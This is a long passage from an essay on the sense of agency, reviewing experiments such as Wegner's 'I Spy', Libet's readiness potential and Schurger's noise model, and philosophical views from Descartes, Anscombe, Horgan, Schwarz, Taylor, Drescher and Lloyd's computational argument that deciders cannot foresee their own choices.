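A more serious problem is how to interpret the ratings. Nahmias points out that an increase from about 45 to about 60 does not mean that students felt they had made the stop. One would expect ratings near the middle of the scale from people who can't tell which of two pairs of hands stopped the board. The students also rated their *intention*, and many said afterwards that they had searched the picture for the toys they heard named. A student who had been looking for the swan may really have intended to stop there, even though someone else stopped the board. *Conscious intention*, a philosophical paper, discusses the experiment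 as apparent evidence that people can be wrong about whether they intended something. But the scale could not distinguish that mistake from correctly reporting an intention while wrongly guessing who had carried it out.

Nobody seems to have published an exact replication, but several related experiments had similar results. In one that Wegner called "helping hands", participants stood before a mirror while another person's arms appeared where their own would be. Participants who heard each instruction before the arms carried it out reported more control over them. According to Nahmias, the increase was only about 1 point on a 7-point scale, and the average stayed below 3. In a talk that the Association for Psychological Science reported as *The Mind's Self-Portrait*, Wegner described another experiment in which participants stuck pins in a voodoo doll and the supposed victim then complained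 of a headache. Participants who had been told to think evil thoughts about the victim were more inclined to believe they had caused the headache. Well-timed thoughts do seem to influence people's judgements of authorship, but in "I Spy" and "helping hands" they did not make people confident that they were in control.

### Acting without the feeling of acting

Facilitated communication was meant to help people with communication disorders to type. A facilitator holds or steadies the person's hand over a keyboard. Facilitators often feel strongly that they are helping someone else to communicate, but Wegner and Wheatley cite research that traces the content of the messages entirely to the facilitators.

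Wegner and Fuller reproduced something similar with students. Each student placed one finger on a "yes" key and another on a "no" key, and a partner rested their own fingers on top. The experimenters asked the student to sense the partner's unconscious muscle movements and press the keys on the partner's behalf. The student then heard easy questions, such as whether the capital of the United States is Washington, and believed the partner heard them too, but the partner heard nothing. Students still answered correctly 87 per cent of the time, and attributed 37 per cent of the influence on their answers to the partner. Wegner argues that the exclusivity condition failed because the partner was a plausible rival cause.

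These students produced the answers, but it is less clear whether they controlled them. Although the answers depended on what the students knew, the students intended to pass on somebody else's answer and failed to do so. They still attributed most of the influence to themselves, so they had lost only part of the sense of agency. Dowsers may lose more of it. A forked stick held under tension swings sharply when the wrists move slightly. The dowser can't easily connect the swing with anything she meant to do, so it seems to come from the stick.

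Brain damage can cause anarchic hand, also called alien hand syndrome, in which a person's hand performs complicated actions against her wishes. One patient's left hand groped for nearby objects, picked at her clothes and grasped her throat while she slept, so she went to bed with the arm tied down. She never denied that the hand was hers, so her sense of ownership was intact even though she had lost her sense of agency for it. Another patient was playing checkers when his left hand made a move he didn't want. He took the move back with his right hand, and the left hand made it again.

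Wegner used such cases to show that actions which look voluntary can occur without the experience of will, but they do not show that the sense of agency is unreliable. The checkers player's left hand moved the piece when he intended it to stay where it was, so he was right to feel that he did not control the hand. As Nahmias notes, such patients would be mistaken only if they thought that their own brains and bodies were not responsible for the movement. Patients whose hands moved when the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield stimulated their brains during operations in the 1950s were also right to feel that they had not controlled the movement. One told him, "I didn't do that, you did that."

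### Libet's clock

The most famous evidence against conscious control concerns actions that people feel they have chosen. Before a person moves at a time she has chosen, the voltage at the top of her scalp slowly becomes more negative, sometimes starting more than a second before the movement. Physiologists call this the readiness potential. In *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983) asked whether people become aware of wanting to move before or after the readiness potential begins.

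A participant watched a spot of light circle a screen once every 2.56 seconds. She waited for one full turn and then flexed her fingers or wrist whenever she felt like it. Afterwards she reported where the spot had been when she first became aware of wanting to move. Libet and colleagues averaged the brain recordings over series of 40 movements, because the readiness potential is too faint to measure reliably from a single movement. The results came from five students. The table gives average times relative to the first activity in the muscle.

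| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| Readiness potential begins, in series with some planning ahead | −1,025 ms |
| Readiness potential begins, in series of spontaneous movements | −535 ms |
| Participant reports first wanting to move | −204 ms |
| Participant reports actually moving | −86 ms |
| Muscle becomes active | 0 ms |

In the spontaneous series, the potential began about 350 milliseconds before the reported wish to move. Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain can begin to initiate a voluntary act before the person is aware of any decision. Libet thought that a person could still consciously veto the movement after the potential had begun. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* objects that this preserves only part of our moral responsibility, because doing right often requires acting and not just suppressing an urge.

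The reported times cannot be quite right. Participants said that they had moved 86 milliseconds before their muscles became active, and when the experimenters gave them a faint pulse on the hand, they placed it 47 milliseconds too early on average. These errors are too small to account for the gap of 350 milliseconds. But *Free Will and Neuroscience* reviews later experiments which suggest that people partly reconstruct the time of their intention from what happens *after* they act. Lau and colleagues applied a magnetic pulse to an area at the front of the brain that helps prepare movements. When the pulse came 200 milliseconds after the movement, people reported an earlier intention than they otherwise did. Banks and Isham played a sound slightly after a button press to make the press seem later, and people reported a later intention too. These findings support Wegner's view that people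 infer their intentions, but also make the reports less useful for establishing when an intention began.

It is also unclear which decision Libet was timing. *The performance of mind* points out that the participants had already consciously decided to flex their wrists. Only the exact moment remained undecided, and they had agreed not to plan it.

Aaron Schurger and colleagues raised a deeper objection in 2012, when they questioned whether the start of the readiness potential marks a decision at all. In their model, activity in the brain drifts up and down at random, and the person moves when it happens to cross a threshold. If x is the level of activity, its change over a short time Δt is

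Δx = (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt

Here I is a weak, constant push towards moving, which comes from the instruction to move at some point. The term kx is a leak that pulls the activity back down, ξ is a new random number at each step, and c sets the size of the noise. Without noise, x would settle at I/k, just below the threshold, and the person would never move. The noise eventually produces a run of upward fluctuations that takes x over the threshold.

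Libet's method would produce a gradual rise from such a process even if no decision had been made when the rise began. Suppose a river rises and falls at random and floods a town whenever it passes a certain mark. If we line up the records of the days before each flood and average them, the average will climb smoothly towards the mark. That doesn't mean a flood was already bound to happen when the climb began, since on many other days the river rose just as far and then fell again. Those days are missing from the average because no flood followed. Similarly, Libet averaged only the periods that ended in a movement. On Schurger's account, the decision comes when the activity crosses the threshold, which is much closer to the movement, and perhaps close to when people report wanting to move.

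A model that reproduces the shape of the potential may still be wrong, because slow preparation after an unconscious decision could produce the same shape. But the model also predicts that the potential will be weak or missing when people have reasons for their choice, because those reasons, rather than noise, would then settle it. Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019), in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, tested this with 18 people and pairs of charities. In deliberate trials, participants pressed a key to choose which charity should receive $1,000. In arbitrary trials they also pressed a key, but both charities got $500 whatever they did. Their choices agreed with their earlier ratings of the charities 91 per cent of the time in deliberate trials and 52 per cent in arbitrary ones, so they evidently took the deliberate trials seriously.

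The readiness potential appeared before arbitrary choices but not, on average, before deliberate ones. Participants took more than twice as long over the deliberate choices, but the difference in readiness potential remained when Maoz and colleagues compared the faster deliberate deciders with the slower arbitrary ones. The potential may not have been completely absent before deliberate choices. Five of the 18 participants showed a significant downward slope in voltage before deliberate choices, compared with 14 before arbitrary ones, and some tests for a complete absence were inconclusive.

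The experiment means that we cannot assume Libet's result about the timing of a wrist movement also holds for choices that people care about. It does not show that conscious thought caused the donations, because Maoz and colleagues did not ask when participants became aware of deciding, and an unconscious process that leaves no readiness potential could have produced the choices.

The noise model may not fully explain the readiness potential either. In *The readiness potential reflects detailed prediction of action outcome*, Gärtner, Dercksen and colleagues (2025) had 36 people press buttons at their own pace and varied how predictable the sensory result was. They concluded that the potential carries information about the expected outcome, which random drift would not. This doesn't restore Libet's interpretation, because expecting a particular result from a press is different from having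 decided when to press.

### Ratings as guesses

Most of the evidence for false feelings of control, including "I Spy", consists of ratings, which are sensitive to things other than control, such as how easy the action feels. In a 2010 experiment, Dorit Wenke, Stephen Fleming and Patrick Haggard flashed an arrow too briefly to be seen, just before people pressed a left or a right key. A coloured patch then appeared. People reported more control over the colour when the hidden arrow had pointed to the key they pressed, although it had given them no more influence over the colour. The arrow had presumably made the response easier to select. Success has a similar effect. Wegner and Wheatley cite a 1975 experiment by Langer and Roth, in which people who did well early on at predicting a chance event tended to think they had some control over it.

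Reddy (2020), in *The Explicit Sense of Agency*, argues that such ratings are guesses people make because the experiment has left them uncertain, not reports of a feeling. In a typical design, participants first learn that one key produces a red image and another a blue one. The experimenters then break the link on some trials and tell participants that the image may come from them or from the computer. Participants can no longer know which, so they use a rule of thumb, such as taking credit if the image was the right colour and blaming the computer if it was not. Reddy expects that people certain of their causal role would make no false reports.

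An experiment that Reddy cites shows how far people's reports of their own actions can depart from what their motor system registers. Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump secretly corrected some of the errors that skilled typists made on the screen, and inserted errors that the typists hadn't made. The typists tended to take credit for the corrected words and blame for the inserted errors, but their fingers slowed down only after errors they had made themselves.

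Reddy's broadest claim, that reports never derive from the brain's copies of its motor commands, goes too far. It does not fit Veillette's experiment with muscle stimulation, in which early brain responses predicted people's claims. But nearly all the experiments Reddy criticises ask about a colour, a sound or a cursor, and the argument is persuasive for those. The argument also weakens "I Spy" as evidence of an illusion. If the students were guessing who had stopped the cursor, they need not have had a false *experience* of willing the stop.

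### From particular errors to a general illusion

Nahmias quotes Wegner as writing that our sense of being a conscious agent is "technically wrong all the time", a much wider claim than that people sometimes misjudge what they did. In *The mind's best trick*, Wegner more cautiously says that experiences of conscious will "frequently" depart from the actual causes. Neither claim follows from the cases above, where the errors occurred because a stranger's hands were on the same mouse or experimenters had hidden the true cause. As Nahmias observes, a hologram can make someone see an orange that isn't there, but this doesn't show that seeing an orange isn't usually caused by a real one.

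Nahmias argues that to show conscious intentions never cause actions, one would have to show that the brain processes underlying them have no regular influence on the processes that produce behaviour. He thinks this unlikely, and cites experiments in which monkeys moved a joystick while a computer learned to read the accompanying brain activity. The monkeys eventually stopped moving the joystick and let the computer act on the signals alone. Those signals evidently had a causal role, but the experiments do not show that they correspond to conscious intentions in monkeys, let alone in people.

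In reply to such critics, Wegner denied claiming that thoughts never cause actions and said that his theory was about the *feeling* of causing them. On his view, one system in the brain produces the action while another estimates who was responsible, and the estimate is often right. He also argued that if the feeling gave people direct knowledge of the cause, it would never be wrong. Because it is sometimes wrong, he reasoned, it must always be an estimate, and he concluded that the feeling is never correct.

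The first part of this argument is reasonable, and Nahmias accepts for the sake of discussion that the feeling may come from an inference. But an inference can be correct. A car's fuel gauge measures petrol indirectly, through a float in the tank, and if the float sticks, the gauge can show half full when the tank is empty. The same mechanism also produces the correct readings, so an error doesn't mean that the gauge is always wrong. Calling the feeling an illusion would be justified if it felt infallible, but people seem well aware that they can be mistaken about why they acted.

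Wegner could reply that we can check a fuel gauge by dipping the tank, whereas people usually assume their sense of control is accurate because it seems so to them. This is his best point. Critics have shown that laboratory errors don't prove the sense of agency is usually wrong, but not that it is usually right. Whether it is depends on how often situations in ordinary life resemble those in the laboratory.

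How reliable a person's sense of control is depends partly on how often she has control, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a woman senses control in 98 per cent of the cases where she has it and in 60 per cent of the cases where she lacks it. If she has control in 950 out of 1,000 events, she will sense it correctly 931 times and falsely 30 times, so her sense of control will be right about 97 per cent of the time. If she has control in only 500 of the events, she will sense it correctly 490 times and falsely 300 times, so it will be right only 62 per cent of the time. She is equally poor at recognising a lack of control in both cases, but in the first she would hardly notice. Reaching for a cup is probably like the first case, while steering a meeting or picking shares may be more like the second.

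To settle the matter, researchers would need to ask people at random moments about a large sample of everyday events, and to know who or what controlled each one. Cars that help with steering and keyboards that correct spelling could provide some of this information, because they can record which movements and letters came from the user. The researchers would have to leave the assistance at its normal rate, since increasing it to collect more errors would recreate the contrived conditions of the laboratory.

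Such a study would measure how accurate the sense of control is, but not whether it matters that an intention is conscious. To test that, researchers would have to compare conscious intentions with unconscious ones that were otherwise alike, which nobody knows how to do well. They would also have to look further back than the last half-second before a movement. Nahmias distinguishes an intention to act now from an intention to act later, such as a plan to go jogging this afternoon. People often form such plans through conscious deliberation and later carry them out without thinking about them again. Even if every immediate urge to move came too late to affect the movement, the earlier plan might still be among its causes. Libet's students flexed their wrists because they had agreed to. The readiness potential began at most about a second before each movement, so it cannot show whether that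 agreement was a conscious choice.

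## Whether one can doubt that one acts at all

Wegner's cases show that people can be wrong about whether they did a particular thing. It is harder to imagine being wrong about whether one ever does anything. A woman who wants to settle the question has to think it over, look for evidence and make up her mind, and these seem to be things she does. Several philosophers have therefore held that people know their own actions in a special way, which experiments with cursors and tones do not undermine. They disagree about how far this knowledge extends, and about whether a belief must be true because nobody can give it up.

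### From "I think" to "I act"

René Descartes looked for a belief he could be certain of even if a powerful deceiver were misleading him about everything else. In the *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641), he rejects walking because he cannot walk without a body and he may not have one. He accepts thinking because he must exist for as long as he is thinking. Descartes's *Principles of Philosophy* returns to the example of walking. "I am walking" may be false if it is about a movement of the legs, since people dream that they are walking while they lie in bed, but it is certain if it is about the awareness of walking.

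The claim "I act" has two parts, that I will something and that my body moves. One can doubt the bodily part, but Descartes counts willing as a kind of thinking, so he would say that a man who dreams of walking to the station really does will to walk.

Georg Christoph Lichtenberg, an eighteenth-century physicist, objected in his notebooks that even "I think" claims too much: "It thinks, we should say, just as we say, it lightnings." When lightning flashes, nothing further does the flashing. Similarly, a person who looks inward finds thoughts but no thinker producing them.

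In *A defence of Lichtenberg*, Merlo says the disputed step is from a conscious thought to the judgement "I am thinking". Christopher Peacocke defends that step by arguing that having the concept of thinking requires treating one's own conscious thinking as a conclusive reason to apply the concept to oneself. Merlo replies with an imaginary community, the "poliselfists", who believe that every brain supports several selves. On their view the selves think jointly, just as several premises can jointly imply a conclusion that none of them implies alone. When a poliselfist notices a conscious thought, she judges "We are thinking". She seems to understand "I" and "thinking" perfectly well, and she can't discover by introspection how many selves she has. Merlo concludes that anyone who judges "I am thinking" relies on an assumption about selves that introspection can't justify.

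Peacocke could be right that the poliselfists have misunderstood what thinking is, but even if "I think" can't be doubted, "I act" is easier to doubt. Hennig, in *Lichtenberg's Point*, takes the notebook entry to mean that thoughts often come to us without our producing them. Hennig adds that this is no objection to Descartes, who never claimed that we actively produce all our thoughts. A woman with a tune stuck in her head can truly say that she is thinking of it, even though she would stop if she could, but she can't truly say that she is *acting* if everything in her merely happens. Similarly, if Descartes's deceiver puts thoughts into his mind, Descartes still exists but doesn't produce them. The patient who attributed her thoughts to "this chap, Chris" believed that she was in roughly this position.

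*Descartes' Flash of Insight* tries to recover agency from the act of doubting. It argues that Descartes resolved to doubt, rather than simply finding himself in doubt, and that he struggled against his old habits of belief and withheld his assent from anything uncertain, so the self whose existence he discovers acts as well as thinks. This describes the *Meditations* fairly, but a follower of Lichtenberg can still redescribe every step without mentioning an agent: there was a resolution, then there was doubting, then there was a refusal to assent. The redescription sounds strained but isn't contradictory. So instead of "I act", Descartes's method establishes only that there is willing, or something that seems like willing, and that the person in whom it occurs can hardly think of it as anyone else's.

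### Knowing what one is doing without looking

Anscombe was interested in ordinary knowledge of action, which does not have to withstand a deceiver. Her *Intention*, first published in 1957, introduces "non-observational knowledge" as the knowledge people have of some of their own movements. They can also know a movement's cause without observation, as when someone says why she gave a start. But when her leg jerks in a muscle spasm on the edge of sleep, she can tell without observation that it jerked, but not why. Knowing a movement without observation is therefore not enough to make it an action.

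Anscombe used the question "Why?" to analyse intentional action. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises her example of a man moving his arm up and down. Asked why, he says he is pumping water, and asked why he is doing that, he says he is replenishing the house's supply. He can answer without studying his own behaviour, and his answers give reasons rather than evidence. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* illustrates the difference with a student who says she is going to fail an exam. If this is a prediction, she might support it by saying she hasn't studied. If it is an intention, she might say she wants to annoy her parents, which explains why failing appeals to her, not why it is likely.

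Anscombe also thought that mistakes about one's own action have an unusual form. In her example, a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he takes. If the list says butter and the man takes margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and changing the list won't correct it. But if the detective writes down butter, the mistake is in the record. An agent's knowledge of her own action is more like the list. It can still fail to match what happens, and *Anscombe and Wittgenstein on Knowledge ‘without Observation’* points out that such knowledge must be open to correction in a different way from knowledge of the position of one's limbs.

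Davidson produced the best-known counterexample. A man writes on a stack of paper and carbon sheets, pressing hard to make ten copies at once. He doubts whether the pressure is reaching the bottom sheet. If it is, he is intentionally making ten copies, since that is what he is trying to do, but he doesn't know that he is making ten copies.

One could answer that Davidson's man knows he is pressing hard, or at least that he is trying to make the copies. Anscombe had already rejected this kind of answer, calling it "mad" to say that people know only their intentions, and perhaps their bodily movements, and find out the rest by observation. Newstead (2009), in *Interpreting Anscombe's Intention §32ff*, defends her by arguing that most commentators have neglected the role of practical knowledge, the knowledge a person has of what she is intentionally doing. This defence is most convincing for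 actions that people can check and correct as they go, but Davidson's man has just one attempt. If he could lift the sheets and go over the faint letters again, he might know that he was making ten copies in the way that a builder knows he is building a house when only the walls are up.

The example refutes the claim that people always know they are doing whatever they are intentionally doing. It doesn't refute the weaker claim that they always know what they are doing under some description, since the man knows that he is writing. But the weaker claim doesn't answer a sceptic, because the man's knowledge that he is writing depends on his hand and pen working as usual, and the sceptic asks how he knows that they are. Even knowledge of one's movements seems to depend partly on the senses, since I.W., the man without a sense of limb position, seemed unaware of his own gestures when he couldn't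 see his hands.

Anscombe also held that the word "I" does not refer, and *What am I and What am I doing?* argues that this claim and her account of action belong together. If so, she could agree with Lichtenberg that nobody finds a self by looking inward and still accept "I am pumping water", because the man who says this is not reporting that he has found a self.

### Whether there is a sense for acting

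If people know their actions without observation, they presumably do not sense that they are acting. *Agentive awareness is not sensory awareness* (Mylopoulos, 2014) defends this conclusion against Tim Bayne, whose chapter *The sense of agency* treats experiences of agency as perceptions. Mylopoulos argues that a sensory experience of acting would have to belong to a familiar sense or a new one, and she finds no plausible candidate of either kind.

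The best familiar candidate is the sense of limb position and movement. But the movements that Penfield's patients disowned were smooth and coordinated, and presumably felt much the same in the limb as voluntary ones. Frith could reply that the sensations differ because the brain weakens the ones it predicts. Mylopoulos answers that the tickling experiments found weakening only in the touch that a movement caused, not in the feeling of the movement itself.

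Brain scans don't settle the matter. In one study, hypnotised people raised their own arms while believing that a pulley was lifting them, and parts of their brains were more active than when they knew they were raising them themselves. In another, the primary sensorimotor cortex was almost equally active whether people bent their elbows or a motor did it for them. Mylopoulos also cites an experiment by Desantis and colleagues in which participants' key presses caused every tone, but participants judged the tones quieter when they *believed* they had caused them. The belief seems to have weakened the sensation, whereas the weakened sensation would have to come first if it were the source of people's awareness that they are acting.

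Bayne proposes a new sense, located in the comparator. Mylopoulos objects that senses take in physical energy, such as light, while the comparator takes in predictions and signals that the brain has already processed. If comparing two representations were enough for a sense, people would have an arithmetical sense for telling which of two sums is larger. She also describes Mrs GP, a patient with anarchic hand. At a family dinner, Mrs GP's left hand put some leftover fish bones into her mouth, and a little later it grabbed the ice cream her brother was licking. The hand located and grasped these things without difficulty, so the comparator's predictions presumably matched the feedback. Bayne's proposal therefore implies that she should have felt she was acting, but she didn't.

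An argument by elimination can fail if it leaves out a candidate, and nobody measured what Mrs GP's comparator registered. Still, Mylopoulos gives good reasons to doubt that people perceive their agency the way they perceive colours. This fits Anscombe's view, but it doesn't show that awareness of acting is knowledge, because an inference of the kind Wegner described would not be sensory either and could easily be wrong.

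### What the experience of acting represents

In *Causal Compatibilism about Agentive Phenomenology*, Horgan takes it for granted that there is something it is like to act, and asks what would have to be true for that experience to be accurate. When you raise your hand and make a fist, you experience *yourself* as the source of the movement. You don't experience a wish and then your hand happening to go up, or the wish moving your hand as one billiard ball moves another. You also experience the movement as having a purpose, as you do even when you take out your keys at the office door without thinking. Finally, you experience it as something you could have refrained from doing. Horgan thinks that even someone who hands over her wallet at gunpoint experiences her action this way.

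There are three reasons to suspect that such an experience is always false. First, every physical event that has a cause may have a complete physical cause. Second, the past and the laws of nature may together allow only one future. Third, if your beliefs and desires cause your movement, they, rather than you, seem to be its source. The third reason is surprising because, on the standard theory, a movement must have such causes to be an action.

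Horgan replies that although people don't experience their movements as the effects of earlier events when they act, this doesn't mean they experience them as *not* being such effects. He reports that he can't tell by introspection whether the experience of acting rules out earlier causes, so he looks for other evidence. People constantly describe actions as free without asking whether the brain is deterministic, and friendship, blame and the law all rely on such descriptions. Animals probably have experiences of acting too. A bear needs to distinguish berries it can reach from a boulder that is rolling towards it whatever it does. This distinction is real even in a deterministic world, and the bear wouldn't get more berries by also experiencing itself as an uncaused cause. Horgan concludes that the experience of acting very probably doesn't rule out earlier causes and is normally accurate.

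He must then explain why so many people feel that physical causes would make their agency unreal. He says that nobody can experience one movement both as her own doing and, like a wince of pain, as the inevitable effect of her mental state, so people assume that no movement could *be* both. He adds that raising the philosophical question leads people to use "free" in an unusually strict sense.

The distinction between not representing causes and representing their absence shows that physical causation does not by itself make the experience false. The argument about bears is weaker, because natural selection can favour a false representation if it is simpler and works as well as a true one. Horgan also accepts that the experience is accurate only if people's reasons cause their behaviour. If Wegner's unconscious processes produced behaviour without those reasons contributing, the experience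 would be false.

### A robot that cannot doubt its own commands

In *The Mystery of Agency*, Schwarz explains how a useful but false picture of one's own choices might arise. He begins with a doctor, Jill, who has to choose between three drugs. Drug A would relieve her patient's mild skin complaint. Of drugs B and C, one would cure it and the other would kill him, and she can't find out which is which. Given what she knows, she ought to give drug A. But she can't strictly rule out that somebody has emptied the packet, or that she is about to have her first epileptic seizure, and if she can't give the drug, it seems wrong to say that she ought to. We might say instead that she ought to open the packet, or to try to open it, or at least to will to open it. This series of replacements can end only if there is some act of willing that she always knows she can perform.

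Willing seems even stranger given how people compare options. They consider what would follow from a choice and ignore what would have led to it, as if the choice came from outside the natural order. For example, Jack, who isn't rich, can go to town by bus for £2 or hire a limousine for £2,000. He would hire the limousine only if he were immensely rich, but it would be absurd to advise him to hire it on the grounds that he would then be rich. People thus seem to credit themselves with an infallible power to will things and to suppose that nothing causes them to use it, a picture Schwarz calls crazy.

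He then asks how one would design a robot. An electrical signal in a red wire normally raises the robot's left arm, but when the robot stands beside a wall, the same signal presses the arm against the wall. The robot therefore should not represent its option as "raise the left arm". A better design gives it a basic command, X₂, that activates the red wire, and lets it learn by trial and error that X₂ usually raises the arm unless something is in the way. The robot has little use for doubts about whether it can issue X₂. If it suspected that it couldn't, it would have to decide whether to *try* to issue X₂, and the same doubt could arise about trying. Its database also should not include what causes X₂, or the robot might issue the command to bring about those causes, like someone who hires a limousine in order to be rich. When it issues the command, it records this without consulting its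 sensors.

To the robot, its commands would seem certain, always available and uncaused. An engineer would see a processor sending current down a wire, and would know that a flat battery could stop it. Schwarz suspects that evolution designed people in roughly this way, although he admits the model is highly idealised. If the model is even roughly right, Anscombe was too quick to call the retreat to intentions mad, because the robot knows its commands directly but knows their effects only from experience.

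The robot also weakens any argument from "I cannot doubt that I will" to "I will". It is certain because of how its database is designed, and it would be just as certain if its picture of willing were wrong. The robot does control its arm, since with different goals it would have issued a different command. It correctly believes that what it does depends on its choices, but it also mistakenly believes that those choices come from outside the causal order. Horgan thinks human experience doesn't include this mistake, while Schwarz thinks people are implicitly committed to it. By Horgan's own account, we can't find out by introspection which of them is right.

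### Starting from the agent

Schwarz starts with wires and explains why an agent made of them would take its choices for granted. Jessica Taylor, who has written on decision theory and the philosophy of science, instead takes an agent's choices for granted and tries to use them to explain causes, physical laws and finally the wires.

Her agent can observe, compute and act. Following Karl Popper, who held that a scientific hypothesis must be open to refutation, she asks which statements such an agent could show to be false. The agent can refute "I will take action A" by taking action B, so that statement can't be a law for the agent. The same is true of "I will take the action this formula gives" if the agent can work out the result in time, just as a man who calculates that he will order the soup can order the salad instead.

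The agent can also test statements about consequences, such as "If I take action A, I will immediately observe O", by taking the action and looking. Taylor extends this to causes. Only an agent who can strike a match can test in this way whether striking it makes it light. Taylor defines causation by what an agent could find out by acting, much as the computer scientist Judea Pearl defines it by interventions from outside a system. The agent can also test laws of physics. It chooses a height, drops an object from it and compares a camera's record of the fall with what constant gravity would predict. If the law is false for some height the agent could choose, the agent can discover this.

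Finally, the agent can form hypotheses about itself. If it finds a computer with a camera, a motor and a complete record of its past states, it might wonder whether it is running on that computer. According to Taylor, the hypothesis is false if the agent could take some course of action on which it and the computer would observe or do different things at the same moment. For example, the agent might raise an arm and then find from the record that the motor lowered one. If no course of action would produce a mismatch, the agent "effectively" runs on the computer. The agent can't refute this hypothesis in the way it refuted "I will take action A", because it learns what the computer did at each moment only afterwards. An agent can therefore treat its choices as basic and still believe that a machine carries them out.

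Gary Drescher also tries to reconcile choice with mechanism, but he judges agency from outside. His book *Good and Real* describes a "choice machine", which contains assertions about what would happen if it took various actions, and which selects an action to achieve a goal. We can ask whether the action achieved the goal, whether another would have done better, and whether the machine would have acted differently if its assertions had been different. These questions have answers even if everything the machine will ever do was fixed when it was switched on. For example, if a chess program loses its queen because it overlooked a bishop, we can establish what it was trying to do and what it would have played if it had noticed the bishop.

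On Drescher's account, it makes sense to doubt whether one is an agent, because the answer depends on facts about a mechanism that someone could investigate. Taylor rules out this doubt, since on her account an agent must already be acting before it can test any claim about mechanisms. She does not expect to disagree with Drescher about the results of experiments, but she rejects his claim that the machine's future is unalterably fixed, because no agent inside the world has a standpoint from which its own future is settled.

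An obvious objection is that Taylor assumes the agency in question. She admits at the outset that her account treats a kind of free will as basic. Her argument that the agent can refute "I will take action A" depends on the agent being able to take action B, but a determinist who thinks it was always going to take action A will deny that it could do otherwise in her sense. Determinism also doesn't require anyone to know the formula in advance, and Taylor claims to have refuted only the version in which the agent knows it.

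She replies that physics relies on the same assumption. People believe physics because it explains their observations, including the results of experiments that somebody had to carry out. A testable hypothesis is one that someone is *able* to test. So anyone who appeals to physics to show that nobody ever acts undermines the reasons for believing physics.

This is a strong reply to someone who denies agency altogether, but it doesn't support everything that Taylor builds on it. A choice machine could drop objects from different heights, compare the records and reject a false law of gravity, even if its program had fixed every height in advance. The experiment needs a machine that responds properly to the evidence and doesn't pick only the heights at which the law happens to hold. So physics may need agents of Drescher's kind without needing choices that nothing determines.

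One of Taylor's critics pressed the objection with an example from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. The critic imagined that intelligent creatures evolved on such a grid and that some of them concluded that free will must be a basic feature of reality. Watching from outside, we could explain everything they did and said by the rules, and we would think they were confused. The critic asked why we should suppose our own case is different. Taylor answered that an outside observer has direct access only to a pattern of cells. To find creatures and choices in the pattern, the observer must apply concepts she already uses in her own life. The creatures could say the same about us, and although both sides might eventually agree on a neutral description, each would have to begin from its own point of view.

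Taylor is probably right about where inquiry has to begin. But a surveyor has to begin from where she is standing, and the shape of the hills doesn't depend on where she stands. Taylor would reply that even the phrase "the shape of the hills" refers to something only from somebody's standpoint. That is a claim about how words refer, and it would take a further argument to show that agency is basic in the world itself.

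Taylor calls the view as it stands "near-solipsistic", because it contains a single agent who forms a conception of the world, and she has yet to define what it would mean for others to exist. Anyone can ask Drescher's questions about any machine, but a machine could pass all his tests without having any experiences. Taylor's agent can locate one observer immediately, because it is that observer, but it has no comparable way to find a second.

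## Why a deciding system cannot foresee all its own choices

Taylor's agent can refute a prediction of its own next action only if it can work the prediction out in time. In *A Turing test for free will*, the physicist Seth Lloyd (2013) argues that no decider can always work out its choices in advance, even if fixed laws determine everything it does, and that this is why deciders feel free. As an example, he describes the years when he and his wife went to lunch at the same restaurant in Santa Fe. He would pore over the menu, feeling that he might order anything, and then order the half plate of chile rellenos, as his wife had known all along he would.

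Lloyd explains the openness of a choice through the theory of computation, which applies to deciders whether or not they contain any randomness. He does not rely on the randomness of some quantum events, pointing out that when people can't make up their minds and toss a coin, the toss settles the matter instead of them.

### Flipping the diagonal

Some computer programs finish and others run forever. A program that counts up from 1 until it reaches 100 will stop, and one that counts up from 1 until it reaches a negative number won't. Many programs are harder to judge. If a program searches for a number with some rare property, we could watch it for a year without learning whether it will ever stop. The halting problem is to find one method that determines, for any program and any input, whether the program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no such method exists.

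Lloyd applies the proof to decisions. He defines a decider as anything that takes in what it needs to make a decision, processes it and gives the result. He assumes that a computer could in principle simulate this process, as seems to be true of anything that obeys the known laws of physics. He considers only yes-or-no problems, so a decider may answer yes, answer no or deliberate forever. A general predictor would be a program that determines which of these will happen for every decider and every problem.

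Suppose we number the deciders and the problems and write the decisions in a table. Here is one corner of it, with invented entries.

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | **Yes** | No | No | Yes |
| Decider 2 | Yes | **Yes** | No | No |
| Decider 3 | No | Yes | **No** | Yes |
| Decider 4 | No | No | Yes | **Yes** |
| Contrary decider | No | No | Yes | No |

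We get the bottom row by reversing each answer on the diagonal, shown in bold. The contrary decider can't be the same as any of the four deciders above it. For example, it agrees with Decider 4 on three problems but differs on Problem 4.

So far there is no paradox, because we could add the contrary decider to the list as Decider 5. But if somebody writes a general predictor, the contrary decider can use it to cover the whole endless table. Given Problem k, it runs the predictor on Decider k and Problem k. It answers no if the prediction is "yes", and yes if the prediction is "no" or "never answers". The contrary decider is itself a program, so it has its own row in the table, say row 700. Given Problem 700, it runs the predictor on its own decision and does the opposite, so the predictor is wrong about at least one decision.

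The programmer could patch the predictor by adding the right answer for that case. But the patched predictor is a new program, and somebody could build a new contrary decider around it. Lloyd notes that better predictors may fail less often, but every predictor will sometimes fail.

### Deciding before a deadline

Real deciders have limited time. A dog that hasn't fled by a certain point, for example, has to fight. Lloyd therefore gives each decider T computational steps and counts a failure to answer by then as a no. This avoids the halting problem, because anyone can find out the decision by running the decider for T steps. The remaining question is whether a general predictor could find it in fewer steps.

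Lloyd uses a method from the computer scientists Hartmanis and Stearns to show that it could not. Suppose the limit is 1,000 steps. If the predictor needs 900 steps to predict the contrary decider, and reversing the result takes one more, the contrary decider answers at step 901, in time to make the prediction false. If the predictor needs 1,500 steps, the contrary decider is still running it at step 1,000, and its silence counts as a no. The predictor can then correctly output "no", but 500 steps too late. So any general method of predicting decisions made within time T must sometimes take longer than T. (The proof ignores the extra step for the reversal.)

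The same argument applies to a decider that tries to predict itself. To simulate its own deliberation, it has to go through that deliberation and also do the work of simulating it. In Lloyd's words, "It is less efficient to simulate yourself than it is simply to be yourself." On his account, a person choosing from a menu doesn't know what she will choose until she has finished deliberating, so the outcome seems open to her even if it was always going to be the same.

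### Four questions

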